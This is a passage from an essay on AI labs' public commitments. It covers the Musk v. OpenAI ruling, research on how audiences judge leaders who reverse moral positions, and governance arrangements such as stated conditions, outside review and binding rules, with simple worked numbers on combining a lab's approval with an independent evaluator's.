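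*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court dismissed claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late. Time limits of this kind usually depend on when the person suing knew or should have known about the alleged wrong, so Musk's knowledge mattered more to the outcome than the founders' intentions. Even a ruling on the merits might have left the founders' sincerity undecided, because neither claim necessarily requires proof of a lie.

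Sincerity also mattered more for some of the remedies Musk wanted than for others. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity, reverse OpenAI's restructuring, and remove Altman from the board. If OpenAI had misused charitable assets, the first two could have made up for the misuse regardless of what Altman had believed. Removing him would have made more sense if he had been dishonest, or if the court had other reasons not to trust him with a charity.

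Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeal would be difficult because the time limit depended on a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a well-supported finding of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. If Musk won on the time limit, the most likely result would be further proceedings on his claims, not a ruling that OpenAI's founders had been insincere.

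### How audiences judge a change of mind

Companies also answer to the public, which can judge people harshly for changing their minds. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017), Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt reported 15 studies with a total of 5,552 participants. The participants read about political or business leaders who had changed their position on an issue. Some read that the leader's original argument had been moral, and others that it had been practical.

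Participants saw leaders who had abandoned a moral position as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had abandoned a practical one. They were harshest on these leaders when they disagreed with the new position, but even participants who fully agreed with it saw more hypocrisy when the old position had been moral.

All the leaders had changed their minds, so the comparison isolates the effect of having made a moral commitment. It doesn't measure how many customers or employees a real company would lose. People reading a short description of a leader may also react differently from people who depend on a company's product.

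Frontier labs risk public backlash when they reverse a commitment because they have often presented their commitments as moral ones. OpenAI promised to benefit humanity, and Anthropic described its commitment to pause as a way to prevent a catastrophe. A lab that expects the public to punish any reversal has a reason to keep a bad policy, deny that its position has changed, or make fewer moral commitments.

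Suppose a lab would lose 2 units by keeping a mistaken policy, 3 units of reputation by admitting the mistake, and 1 unit on average by disguising the change, allowing for the chance that someone finds out. The lab does best by disguising the change. If critics treated honest admissions more gently, so that the lab lost only 0.5 units by admitting a mistake, it would do best by being honest. But it could then also benefit from breaking a useful promise whenever it expected to gain more than 0.5 units.

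Critics can reduce this problem by treating concealment more harshly than the change itself. Miles Brundage did something like this when he criticized OpenAI for misdescribing its earlier caution over GPT-2. If the penalty for a disguised change rose from 1 to 4, the lab would prefer an honest admission to a disguise. But if the penalty for an honest admission stayed at 3, the lab would still rather keep the mistaken policy than admit the mistake.

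### Arrangements that do not depend on sincerity

A promise that states when it stops applying avoids part of this problem, because a lab that stops following it at that point has kept its word. The table considers a lab that promised not to release a certain kind of model and now wants to release one. It compares how four arrangements would affect the lab if it has good new evidence, has talked itself into a convenient belief, or is lying.

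| Arrangement | Lab with good new evidence | Lab with a motivated belief | Lab that is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated in advance | Can release the model once it meets the condition | Has to wait, even though it feels sure | Has to wait or visibly break its word |
| Published reasons for changes | Can show what it learned | Exposes weak evidence to critics | Has to invent reasons that survive checking |
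| Outside review | Can persuade the reviewers | Faces reviewers who don't share its wishes | Has to deceive the reviewers too |
| Binding rules | May have to wait for a change in the rules | Has to comply | Has to comply or risk a penalty |

A lab can state conditions in advance by itself and with little effort. These conditions fail when the lab also decides what they mean, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. An outside body could rule on whether the lab has met them. The lab would also need a way to correct a badly chosen condition, preferably with a delay before the change takes effect, so that it can't rewrite the condition just before a release.

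Published reasons are the weakest of the four by themselves, because people who rationalize are good at producing reasons. But they create a record. If a lab says it dropped a safeguard because a test was unreliable, outsiders can check whether it still relies on that test elsewhere. SB 53 lets developers redact some information from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions.

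Outside reviewers can help only if they have access to the evidence and the lab can't easily replace them. OpenAI's well-being advisers opposed its plan for erotica, but they could only advise. A lab should give reviewers access before any bad news arrives, as Bénabou's model suggests.

Binding rules offer the most protection against a lab that wants to break its word. They are also the hardest to correct if they are mistaken, and large companies may shape them to keep out smaller rivals. Somebody has to be able and willing to enforce them in time. Musk had the money to sue and the judge's permission to go to trial, but he lost because he sued too late. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of outdated rules by setting a date to review them, and the risk of late enforcement by requiring labs to report breaches promptly.

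Combining arrangements can work better than relying on any one of them. For example, a binding rule could allow a release only when both the lab and an independent evaluator find that the model meets a published safety condition. Suppose the lab, eager to launch, would wrongly approve 40% of unsafe models, and the evaluator would wrongly approve 10%. If their errors were independent, only 4% of unsafe models would get through. If both relied on the same faulty test, the figure could be as high as 10%.

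The extra protection would also delay some safe models. If the lab rejected 2% of them and the evaluator rejected 10%, about 12% would be rejected by at least one of the two, again assuming independent errors. Whether the protection justifies the delay depends on how much harm an unsafe model could do and how much people would lose by waiting for a safe one.
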